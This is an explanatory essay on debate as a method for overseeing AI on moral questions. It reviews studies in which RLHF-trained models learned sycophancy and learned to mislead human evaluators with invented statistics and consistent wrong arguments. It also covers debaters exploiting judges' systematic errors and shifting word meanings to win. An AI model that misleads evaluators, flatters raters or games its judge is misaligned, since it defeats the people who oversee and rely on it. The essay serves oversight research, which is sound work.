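# Can debate between AI systems expose persuasive but unsound answers to moral and philosophical questions?

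## Why persuasive answers to value questions are hard to check

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two systems argue for opposing answers, a person reads the exchange, and the system that person judges the winner earns the reward. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the method with small experiments on images and left testing it on "value-laden questions where human biases play a role" to future work.

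A value question is about what is good, right or worth wanting, such as whether people who will live in the future matter as much morally as people alive now. A chatbot can answer such a question fluently, but its training rewards it for pleasing the people who rate its answers. Nobody can look up or measure the correct answer to a value question, so a convincing but badly argued answer is hard to detect.

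### Training on approval

Developers shape chatbots largely through approval-based training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would prefer one to the other. The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting behaviour.

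Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the adjustment does in an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the score, and let $\beta$ measure how hard the developer optimises. The trained model then gives answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

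$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

In an invented example, a model answers the question about future people with a plain, sound essay 80% of the time and an eloquent, unsound one 20% of the time. Raters like the eloquent essay, so it scores one point higher. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the odds of the eloquent essay by $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises its frequency to about 65%. The formula has no term for soundness, so soundness affects the outcome only to the extent that raters notice and prefer it.

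Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to affirm whatever the user seems to believe. They took factual questions in which the user voices a wrong belief, generated 64 responses to each that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. They then generated many answers to each prompt and kept only the top-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement with the error rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Optimising for approval can therefore make answers more or less accurate, depending on what the raters reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that one reason for raters' bias is that they favour responses that match their own opinions. If they are right, approval-based training looks poorly suited to value questions, since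 most raters will already have an opinion on them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to fool people, not just the reward model. They worried that because the reward model imitates human evaluators, including their flaws, a model that learns to exploit the score may also exploit the evaluators. They called the result "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended", because nobody instructs the model to mislead.

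The study used two tasks with ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of anyone's argument for it. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

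| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading; general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

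The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, but they made a better case for their wrong answers. Before RLHF, the reading model often made its errors easy to notice, for instance by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards, it defended one answer consistently, supported it with invented statistics or selective quotation, and made causal mistakes that were harder to spot. This is a problem for value questions, where consistency is one of the few things a reader can check.

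The evaluators seem to have kept trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained on human approval, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that training on approval caused the problem. Three minutes is not long for a passage of that length, so more time might have helped the evaluators. The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than current ones have, and more capable models presumably would not have made the evaluators' task easier.

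### How persuasive current systems are

The best recent measurement of AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18,978 conversations across four preregistered experiments. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

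Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost immediately. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell to zero. Across conditions, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better ($R^2 = 0.89$) than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2 = 0.75$). Participants were also poor at detecting falsehood. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation ($r = 0.05$) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

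Among the participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues reached again five to ten months later, the shift due to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring about public opinion but not about training, because raters give their verdicts within minutes of reading. The researchers prompted the systems to persuade, so the results show that the systems can persuade people, but not how often they do so unprompted. Each participant also heard only one side, with nobody to point out false claims.

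### When nothing happens to expose the error

Wen's group could count mistaken approvals because the correct answers were known. Hackenburg's group could check individual claims, but for the policy positions themselves it could report only how far opinions moved, because there was no correct level of agreement to compare the results with.

People can usually discover an error in a factual answer later, even if it fools everyone at first, for example when someone rereads the passage or the program crashes. The developer can then mark the answer wrong, lower its reward and warn the raters about the trick. But suppose a system uses a flawed argument to persuade its raters that future people count for less. No later event will contradict that conclusion, so the raters stay persuaded, the answer keeps its reward, and the next round of training makes arguments with the same flaw more common. Irving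 and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

Answers to questions outside ethics can also be hard to check. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) draws the same contrast between captioning an image, where people can check the output, and the dispute over scientific realism, where several positions coexist. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) uses the term "conceptual research" for the broader category of work that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate.

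Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful. It argues that people have become reasonably competent at philosophy without an answer key, so AI systems should manage it too. And if moral truth consists in what people would value under ideal conditions, it may be easier to find, because we could in principle verify what someone would value. This argument gives a reason to expect that AI systems could argue well about ethics, but it doesn't defend approval-based training. Whether rewarding systems for convincing people brings out that ability is a separate question, and the results on reading and programming are discouraging.

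### What "sound" can still mean

In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. On value questions, people disagree about whether some of the premises are true, so we use a looser definition here and call an argument sound if each step follows and its premises survive informed criticism. We can check much of this, but not all of it.

Someone might argue that future people count equally and that governments should therefore spend half their budgets on them. A reader can see that the conclusion does not follow without holding any view on future people, because nothing in the argument shows that such spending would help. Another argument might use "discounting the future" at first to mean allowing for the chance that a benefit never arrives, and later to mean giving less weight to a person for being born later. Its conclusion depends on that shift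 in meaning. Many arguments about values also rely on factual claims, such as population projections or estimates of a policy's costs, which are true or false in the usual way.

Another test is whether a verdict changes with details that everybody agrees are irrelevant. If a judge favours equal weight when the present-day case comes first but rejects it when the future case comes first, something other than the merits is affecting the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which even professional philosophers' judgments shifted with the order and framing of cases, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

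Debate tries to supply the last test, survival of informed criticism. This test is never finished, because the next objection may defeat an argument that has survived so far. Even together, the tests do not always decide between competing arguments. For example, one person argues that a date of birth is as irrelevant to moral worth as a place of birth, and another argues that people owe more to those with whom they share a life and a society. Both arguments might pass every test. The tests are still useful because they can expose a bad argument for either conclusion, but they do not settle which of the two good arguments to accept.

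### Reflective equilibrium as the standard

Irving and Askell wanted a target beyond avoiding bad arguments, and took reflective equilibrium from moral philosophy. John Rawls described a method in which a person starts from considered judgments, made while informed, calm and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that explain and extend them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other. For example, someone might believe that a child's death in 2150 is as bad as a child's death today, and also that parents may put their own children first. A principle of strictly equal concern fits the first judgment but is hard to reconcile with the second, so the person has to revise either the principle or the second judgment. The person reaches reflective equilibrium when their principles and judgments agree. In the "wide" version, which Rawls favoured, the person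 must also weigh rival principles and the arguments for and against them.

Irving and Askell turned this into a definition of what an AI system should aim for. The right answer is the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to help them see and avoid their biases. Debate is meant to approximate that answer using a judge who has none of these advantages.

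*A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, notes that philosophers usually use the term for a temporary state, which the next good argument may upset, while many of the forum's members use it for a final state that a person reaches after considering every argument. Irving and Askell's definition needs something close to the final state. The comment also gives reasons to doubt that a unique final state exists. A person might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or might keep changing positions forever.

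Philosophers have raised similar objections for decades, noting that two people can each follow the method faithfully and reach conflicting equilibria, and that one person may be able to reach several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person, and called the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. T. M. Scanlon answers the charge of relativism by asking where two people's reasoning diverged and whether either now sees a mistake. If neither does, both views may be justified, which he regards as pluralism. Other philosophers think there are moral truths and treat equilibrium as evidence of them.

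Irving and Askell concede much of this. They expect disagreement between individuals and between cultures to persist at equilibrium, and say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans. They propose that a system should recognise when a question turns on such disagreement, and then choose an action that is reasonable either way or leave the matter to further human deliberation. That seems sensible for actions that can be postponed, but it does not help a judge choose a winner when two well-argued answers lead to different equilibria. If each person has their own equilibrium, a verdict can be right for one judge and wrong for another. If there are no equilibria, a verdict can at most reward the better argument. Even if everyone shared one equilibrium, nobody can carry out the idealised reflection needed to reach it, so experimenters would have no correct answers to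 check verdicts against.

### Debate, judge and consultancy

In the standard illustration of debate, which OpenAI used in 2018, a person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds good because it is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that might change the person's mind. The person, acting as judge, reads the exchange and picks the winner. In many experiments, a weaker AI model is the judge. Each system earns a reward only for winning, in the hope that being right makes winning easier.

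Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which Bob argues for Bali and the judge may question him, but Alice does not take part. Judges who think to ask about passports may do just as well as in debate, but the others will probably book the flight. Comparing the two conditions shows what an opponent adds beyond the chance to ask questions.

In this example, the dispute depends on how long it takes to get a passport, which the judge can find out. If Alice and Bob debate the question about future people, some of their disagreement will also depend on things the judge can check, such as population figures or whether a word has changed its meaning. Some of it may depend on whether a person's date of birth matters morally, which the judge can't look up.

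## How the debate game is meant to favour sound arguments

In OpenAI's 2018 paper, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described debate as a game with fixed rules and argued that honest play can be expected to win.

### The rules and the hypothesis

A round of the game has five steps:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
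4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

The developer trains the debaters by self-play, in which copies of one model play both sides and training reinforces whatever wins. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way. As in RLHF, another model can learn to predict human verdicts and replace the judge in most games. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer.

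In this version, the debaters choose their own answers, so the rules don't require anyone to defend a falsehood. A debater that expects to lose with a false answer can give the true one, even if its opponent gives the same answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater that misleads the judge should expect to lose, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and Askell restated this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* as the hypothesis that optimal play produces true, useful answers. Both papers present it as a claim to test. Even if it holds, training might not reach optimal play. OpenAI describes a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because they no longer practise it, and then lose to a copy that has started lying again.

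### Why a short debate can settle a large question

The theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. In this argument, a program $H$ replaces the human judge. It reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements, then returns yes or no. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The questions $H$ can settle then depend on who speaks before it decides.

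| Who speaks | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $H(q)$ | P |
| Alice | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Alice and Bob in turn, for polynomially many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

The second row corresponds to ordinary training on human judgments, in which one system proposes an answer and the judge must check it unaided. The third row means that Alice has a statement $x$ such that the judge says yes whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

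Counting primes shows how the extra turns help. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require her to say how many of them are below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is committed to 75 in the upper half, which contains 73, so Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split that range, and Bob again picks a half with a false count. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 961, which Alice has to call prime. The judge divides it by 31 and gives Bob the win. If Alice had given the right total and the right counts, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

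The judge in this example checks one number out of a thousand. The full reason for the answer is a tree of every claim and every possible objection to it, while the debate follows one path from the top to an end point. That path is informative because Bob helped choose it to expose Alice's weakest claim. If the claim he attacks holds up, her other claims presumably would have too. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two Go programs is stronger by counting the score at the end of a game, without understanding the moves.

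This works only under fairly strict rules. A debater that switches answers midway must lose, since otherwise it could escape every objection. Bob must also be able to win by refuting just one of Alice's claims. The second rule works poorly for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, where one piece may fail without much harm to the rest. OpenAI suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated its confidence in it.

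A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows how little the judge needs to read. In a calculation of $s$ elementary steps, Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one that doesn't follow. The judge has to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits: Bob's pointer, the result at that step and its two inputs. For about a million steps, that comes to 23 bits. But the verdict then depends entirely on the judge getting that one check right, and in both papers the judge is a program that never makes a mistake.

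### An experiment with handwritten digits

OpenAI's only formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both named their digits in advance and then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which chose between the two digits. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, so the experimenters compensated by letting the liar try all nine false digits and counting the image as a loss for the honest player if any of them worked. When the liar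 did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The judge remained particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The paper's explanation is that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not show the dark gap that would have ruled out an 8. The liar won by exploiting a weakness in the judge that the rules prevented the honest player from correcting.

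The result supports the claim that having opponents choose the evidence can help a weak judge. It leaves most of the proposal untested, because the experiment involved no language or human judge, the players could not lie about a pixel, and they chose pixels by searching through possible games instead of learning to debate. When people informally played a similar game, arguing about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, the honest side usually won. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that a reader could accept this evidence and still doubt that debate would talk people out of mistaken moral views.

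### When the end points are value judgments

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the general idea behind such methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Whether a number is prime is one such easier problem. It's less clear that an argument about values ends in a question people can judge as reliably.

In an invented example, a city can afford one of two projects. A sea barrier would prevent an expected 300 deaths around 2150, and a clinic would prevent 100 deaths this decade. Alice argues that the city should build the barrier because it would prevent more deaths and each death counts equally. Bob argues for the clinic. He has time for one objection, and Alice may reply to it once.

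| Bob's objection | Alice's reply | What the judge must decide | Reliable judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sea may not rise that far | The figure of 300 already allows for that | Does the figure allow for it? | Yes, Alice wins | Yes, Alice wins |
| People not yet born matter less | A date of birth is no reason to value a life less | Does a date of birth change how much a death matters? | No, Alice wins | Yes, Bob wins |

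Bob chooses the objection, so Alice's answer stands only if she can beat both. With the reliable judge she can, and the barrier wins. The biased judge agrees with the reliable one about the sea but not about dates of birth, so Bob raises dates of birth and the clinic wins. This one mistaken end point reverses the verdict even though the judge gets the other right, because a well-trained Bob will never raise the sea.

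"Biased" here means that the judge would give up this view after full reflection, perhaps because it stems from the clinic's patients being easier to picture. A judge who would keep the view at reflective equilibrium makes no error in choosing the clinic, even though the two debates could have identical transcripts.

The example is also simpler than most moral disputes because one judgment decides it. A real choice might involve fairness to the poor, promises to residents and the city's finances, none of them decisive. Alice can summarise how these considerations combine and let Bob challenge any part of her summary. OpenAI notes that this works perfectly if they combine by something as simple as addition, but may not otherwise. The considerations may also overlap. If two arguments for the barrier rely on the same population forecast, they provide less support together than they appear to.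 According to the post *automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing debate protocols may fail on such questions because they lack a good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

### Treating human judgment as a black box

Complexity theory can accommodate debates that end in a question only a person can decide. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgment as a black box that answers small questions, with no formula for what the answers will be. Its motivating example is a long legal contract, in which the meaning of a clause depends on human interpretation and a misplaced comma can cost millions. No expert has time to check every sentence of every draft that a model produces in training.

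Doubly-efficient debate is also meant to remove an unrealistic assumption from the 2018 argument, which may require the honest debater to carry out an exponentially long calculation. In the new version, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs much less. One theorem covers any question that a procedure consulting human judgment could settle in $T$ steps using $S$ units of memory. It shows that such a question can be debated with the honest side doing work of order $T \log T$ and the judge doing work of order $S \log T$, while the number of questions put to a person stays constant however large $T$ becomes. Further results cover human answers that vary randomly.

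During training, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step and argue about the predictions. The judge consults a real person at only a few steps. Competition between the debaters matters because several central theorems about checking the work of a single powerful system fail when the calculation includes a black box, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since developed efficient protocols that check such calculations using one system and no opponent, so competition may not always be necessary.

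Brown-Cohen and colleagues say informally that if very extensive human reflection could verify a solution, then a debate and a small, fixed amount of human judgment could verify it too. This sounds promising for ethics, since reflective equilibrium requires roughly that kind of extensive reflection. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that careful human analysis could have checked, and it isn't obvious that weighing fairness against lives saved can be divided into such steps.

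A more basic difficulty is that the theorem guarantees only that the debate will reach the same conclusion as the long review. If the same bias would have led the reviewers to discount future lives at every step, the debate will reach that biased conclusion too.

### Debate as an amplifier

Debate's effect on a biased judge depends on how the judge responds when someone points out the bias. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that can make a judge's views better or worse. A biased judge who is willing to adjust can become less biased, because an honest debater has an incentive to expose the bias. If the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, both debaters have an incentive to appeal to it, and the verdicts may become worse than the judge's unaided opinion.

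This suggests a threshold of ability, above which debate improves a judge's verdicts and below which it makes them worse. A small calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how one could arise. Suppose Bob can choose among ten objections, and Alice has two good replies to each. The judge wrongly rejects any given reply with probability $q$, independently of the others, and both debaters know which replies the judge would reject. Bob can win if there is at least one objection for which the judge would reject both replies, which happens with probability

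$$1-(1-q^2)^{10}.$$

A judge who errs on 5% of replies gives the wrong verdict in only about 2.5% of debates, but one who errs on 20% of replies does so in about 34%. The two error rates are equal at roughly 10%. These figures assume that the judge's errors on the two replies are independent. If a judge who rejects one reply always rejects the other too, for instance because both conflict with the same prejudice, the second reply doesn't help Alice, and a judge who errs on 5% of replies gives the wrong verdict in 40% of debates.

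Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition. They say that the region between success and failure could be wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) provides some evidence of variation, as judges were right in 72% of debates about one mystery story and 29% of debates about another. Nobody knows where people stand relative to the threshold on moral questions. The hope in the 2018 paper was that experimenters could at least learn which questions people judge badly and then distrust the verdicts on those, which is harder without an answer key.

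### Does debate just train systems to convince?

Like approval-based training, debate rewards a system as much for sounding right as for being right. "AI safety via debate", the paper that proposed the method, raises this worry under a heading which says that training superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous!"

Proponents of debate reply partly that the obvious remedy, rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, would be worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and the debaters could then earn reward by supporting each other's falsehoods. Debate also didn't introduce the problem, since ordinary reinforcement learning teaches systems to fool whatever scores them, but it adds an opponent that gains from exposing the deception.

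The opponent helps only if it can find the flaw and the judge accepts the refutation. It may fail to find the flaw in a very long argument, a problem that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to address. On value questions, the second condition is the less reliable one. Eli Tyre's post *briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with John Wentworth, argues that on complex questions a sufficiently capable debater could persuade a person of either side about as easily, so as debaters improved, most of what they said would be determined by something other than the truth. A commenter on the post agreed that debate may not lead to the truth if the judge is biased, but argued that every method of forming beliefs depends on its starting assumptions.

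That reply seems right, but it doesn't improve the judge's starting assumptions. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that the optimistic case needs convincing dishonest replies to run out at some point, or at least to be hard to find in training. If a dishonest debater always has another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play. When the question is whether a number is prime, the replies run out once the judge does the division, but a debater arguing about the moral status of future people may always have another intuition to appeal to.

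Recent experience gives some support to the worry. In judge hacking, a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of having the better case. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a weaker AI model as the judge, describes this as the default outcome of debate training with current methods unless the developer restricts the debaters. Word limits prevented it in the paper's experiments, but the paper cautions that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently.

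### Errors that every debater can learn to exploit

Random mistakes are manageable because asking again or asking more people averages them out. Systematic mistakes recur whenever the same kind of question comes up, so training can find them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the paper behind the post on correlated evidence, points out that optimisation concentrates a system's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out UK AISI's plan for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, and Irving, by then at the institute, named systematic human error as a weak point of that plan.

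His 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a modified game. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Before they start, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable, up to the fraction $\varepsilon$. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any other. If the debaters' abilities are unlimited, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

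In the sea barrier example, Alice's reply about dates of birth would fail this test, since Bob could mark that question and reverse the answer. A better reply would be that even if each future death counted half as much, 300 of them would amount to 150, which is still more than 100. This reply works as long as the judge discounts future deaths by less than two thirds. The modified game therefore rewards Alice for finding arguments that work across a range of moral views, which seems useful on value questions whether or not the judge is biased.

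It is hard to decide what $\varepsilon$ should be a fraction of. People might answer 99% of everyday moral questions well, yet trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within the other 1%. Irving acknowledges that this would undo the guarantee. A commenter on the post used computer programs to illustrate the opposite problem. The questions relevant to any one dispute are such a small share of all questions that Bob could mark every one of them. In the barrier example, Bob could mark every question about future people, including the one about half weight, and Alice could establish nothing.

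Another commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can provide better answers in some cases. Where they can't, a developer could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets the safety margin by how high $\varepsilon$ can go before progress stops.

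One could also try using several judges to reduce errors in judgment, rather than protecting the argument from them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If eleven jurors decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so a majority vote can also amplify errors.

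Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this idea to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), they argue that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk, though a majority vote does not remove a bias that most jurors share. They also argue that worst-case robustness matters more than average accuracy. A jury that is right on 95% of questions still gives the wrong verdict if a debater can steer the argument into the other 5%. Carro and colleagues then tested several kinds of jury on factual claims.

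A jury of different ages and nationalities might cancel out a prejudice that a single judge would have brought. But jurors might also disagree because they hold different values, even after careful reflection. The majority verdict would then reflect which view is more common among them, and a debater could win by appealing to that view without having the sounder argument.

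## Cross-examination and arguments too long to check

Even an unbiased judge can lose track of a debate, and a skilled debater can exploit this. In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether honest debaters could reliably beat dishonest ones, with people playing both the debaters and the judge. The team wanted to find out before anyone relied on debate to train AI systems.

### How dishonest debaters won

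*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments, which took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that confuse most people. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It chose this high threshold because it wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage rather than a slight one.

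The early free-form debates between people did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. They also won by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. They could then make statements that were each true and still reach the wrong answer, while the honest debater spent the debate attacking that breakdown instead of presenting a better one.

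The team responded with stricter rules. Both debaters wrote at the same time and supported their answers with two to four short claims. Each then objected to the other's claims, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute.

These rules made it harder to change the subject, but debaters could still shift the meaning of a claim once someone attacked it. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise. If it means the ice and the air together, more displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't change. Whichever step the honest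 debater challenged, the dishonest one switched to the meaning that made that step true.

The honest debater could try to explain the trick, but each argument had to fit into 250 characters, and judges did not reliably follow the explanation. Judges also could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters wrote ambiguous sentences too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. For AI debaters, it works as follows:

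1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent chooses the statement and sends the copy a question of up to 200 characters.
3. The copy answers. It has seen the debate up to its own statement but nothing afterwards, so it doesn't know which part of its argument the opponent attacked or how the original has defended it since.
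4. The opponent may repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to quote.
5. The judge reads the quoted answer alongside what the debater is claiming now.

Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to rely on an ambiguous word. If the debater's copies always give the word the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever step fails under that meaning. If they give different meanings, the opponent quotes the contradiction. If they refuse to answer, the opponent can quote the refusal when the debater next relies on the word.

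Human debaters can't be copied, so the team used replays instead. When someone gave an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the debaters returned to that round and replayed the debate with the statement's meaning fixed. The team also proposed having debaters work in pairs, with one partner leaving the room and later answering from notes.

In the complexity theory of debate, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Suppose Alice claims a result for a calculation in which each intermediate state is too long for the judge to read. In the basic game, she can only summarise a state, and a vague summary may seem to fit the states before and after it even if no exact version fits both. With cross-examination, Bob can ask Alice's saved copy for any single digit of a state,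 so the copy serves as something like a complete written record. He can then narrow the dispute to one false step that the judge can check, as in the prime-counting example. If Alice changes a digit to rescue that step, Bob can quote the copy to show that she has contradicted it.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows everything the other knows. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change its own. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but has to agree with its own copies, and the opponent may be a copy of the same model.

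### An argument with two meanings of "harm"

The iceberg trick would work just as well in ethics. In an invented example, a city plans to drain its aquifer over the next fifty years, which will leave its residents in 2150 short of water. The plan will also affect who moves to the city, who meets whom and when they have children. The residents in 2150 will therefore be different individuals from those who would otherwise have been born. Alice argues that the plan does not wrong them:

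- An act wrongs people only if it harms them.
- Draining the aquifer harms nobody alive in 2150.
- Therefore, draining the aquifer wrongs nobody alive in 2150.

| Meaning of "harm" | Wronging people requires harming them | Draining the aquifer harms nobody alive in 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Causing someone to live in a bad condition | Plausible | False, since they will be short of water |
| Making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been | Disputed | True, since they would not otherwise have existed |

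If Bob objects that the residents will go thirsty, Alice replies that they are no worse off, because without the plan they would never have lived. If he objects that a city can wrong people without making them worse off, she replies that by "harm" she means any bad condition the city imposes on them. Each reply sounds reasonable to a judge considering only one of the premises.

Bob therefore asks the copy of Alice saved just after she wrote the argument whether a policy harms someone if it causes them to be born into hardship. The copy can't tell which answer will help, because it doesn't know which premise Bob will attack. If it answers yes, the plan harms the residents by Alice's own definition. If it answers no, Alice has to defend the claim that nobody can wrong people without making them worse off, which is much less obvious. If some copies answer yes and others no, Bob shows the judge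 both answers.

Honest debaters could also contradict themselves. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that honest teammates may give different answers if a question is obscure enough. Moral terms have many borderline cases, such as whether someone in an irreversible coma is still a person. If a debater gives its usual answer 90% of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one different answer about 65% of the time, and the opponent may quote only a different one. Showing the judge all ten answers would help distinguish an occasional slip from a real shift in meaning.

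### When both debaters are consistent

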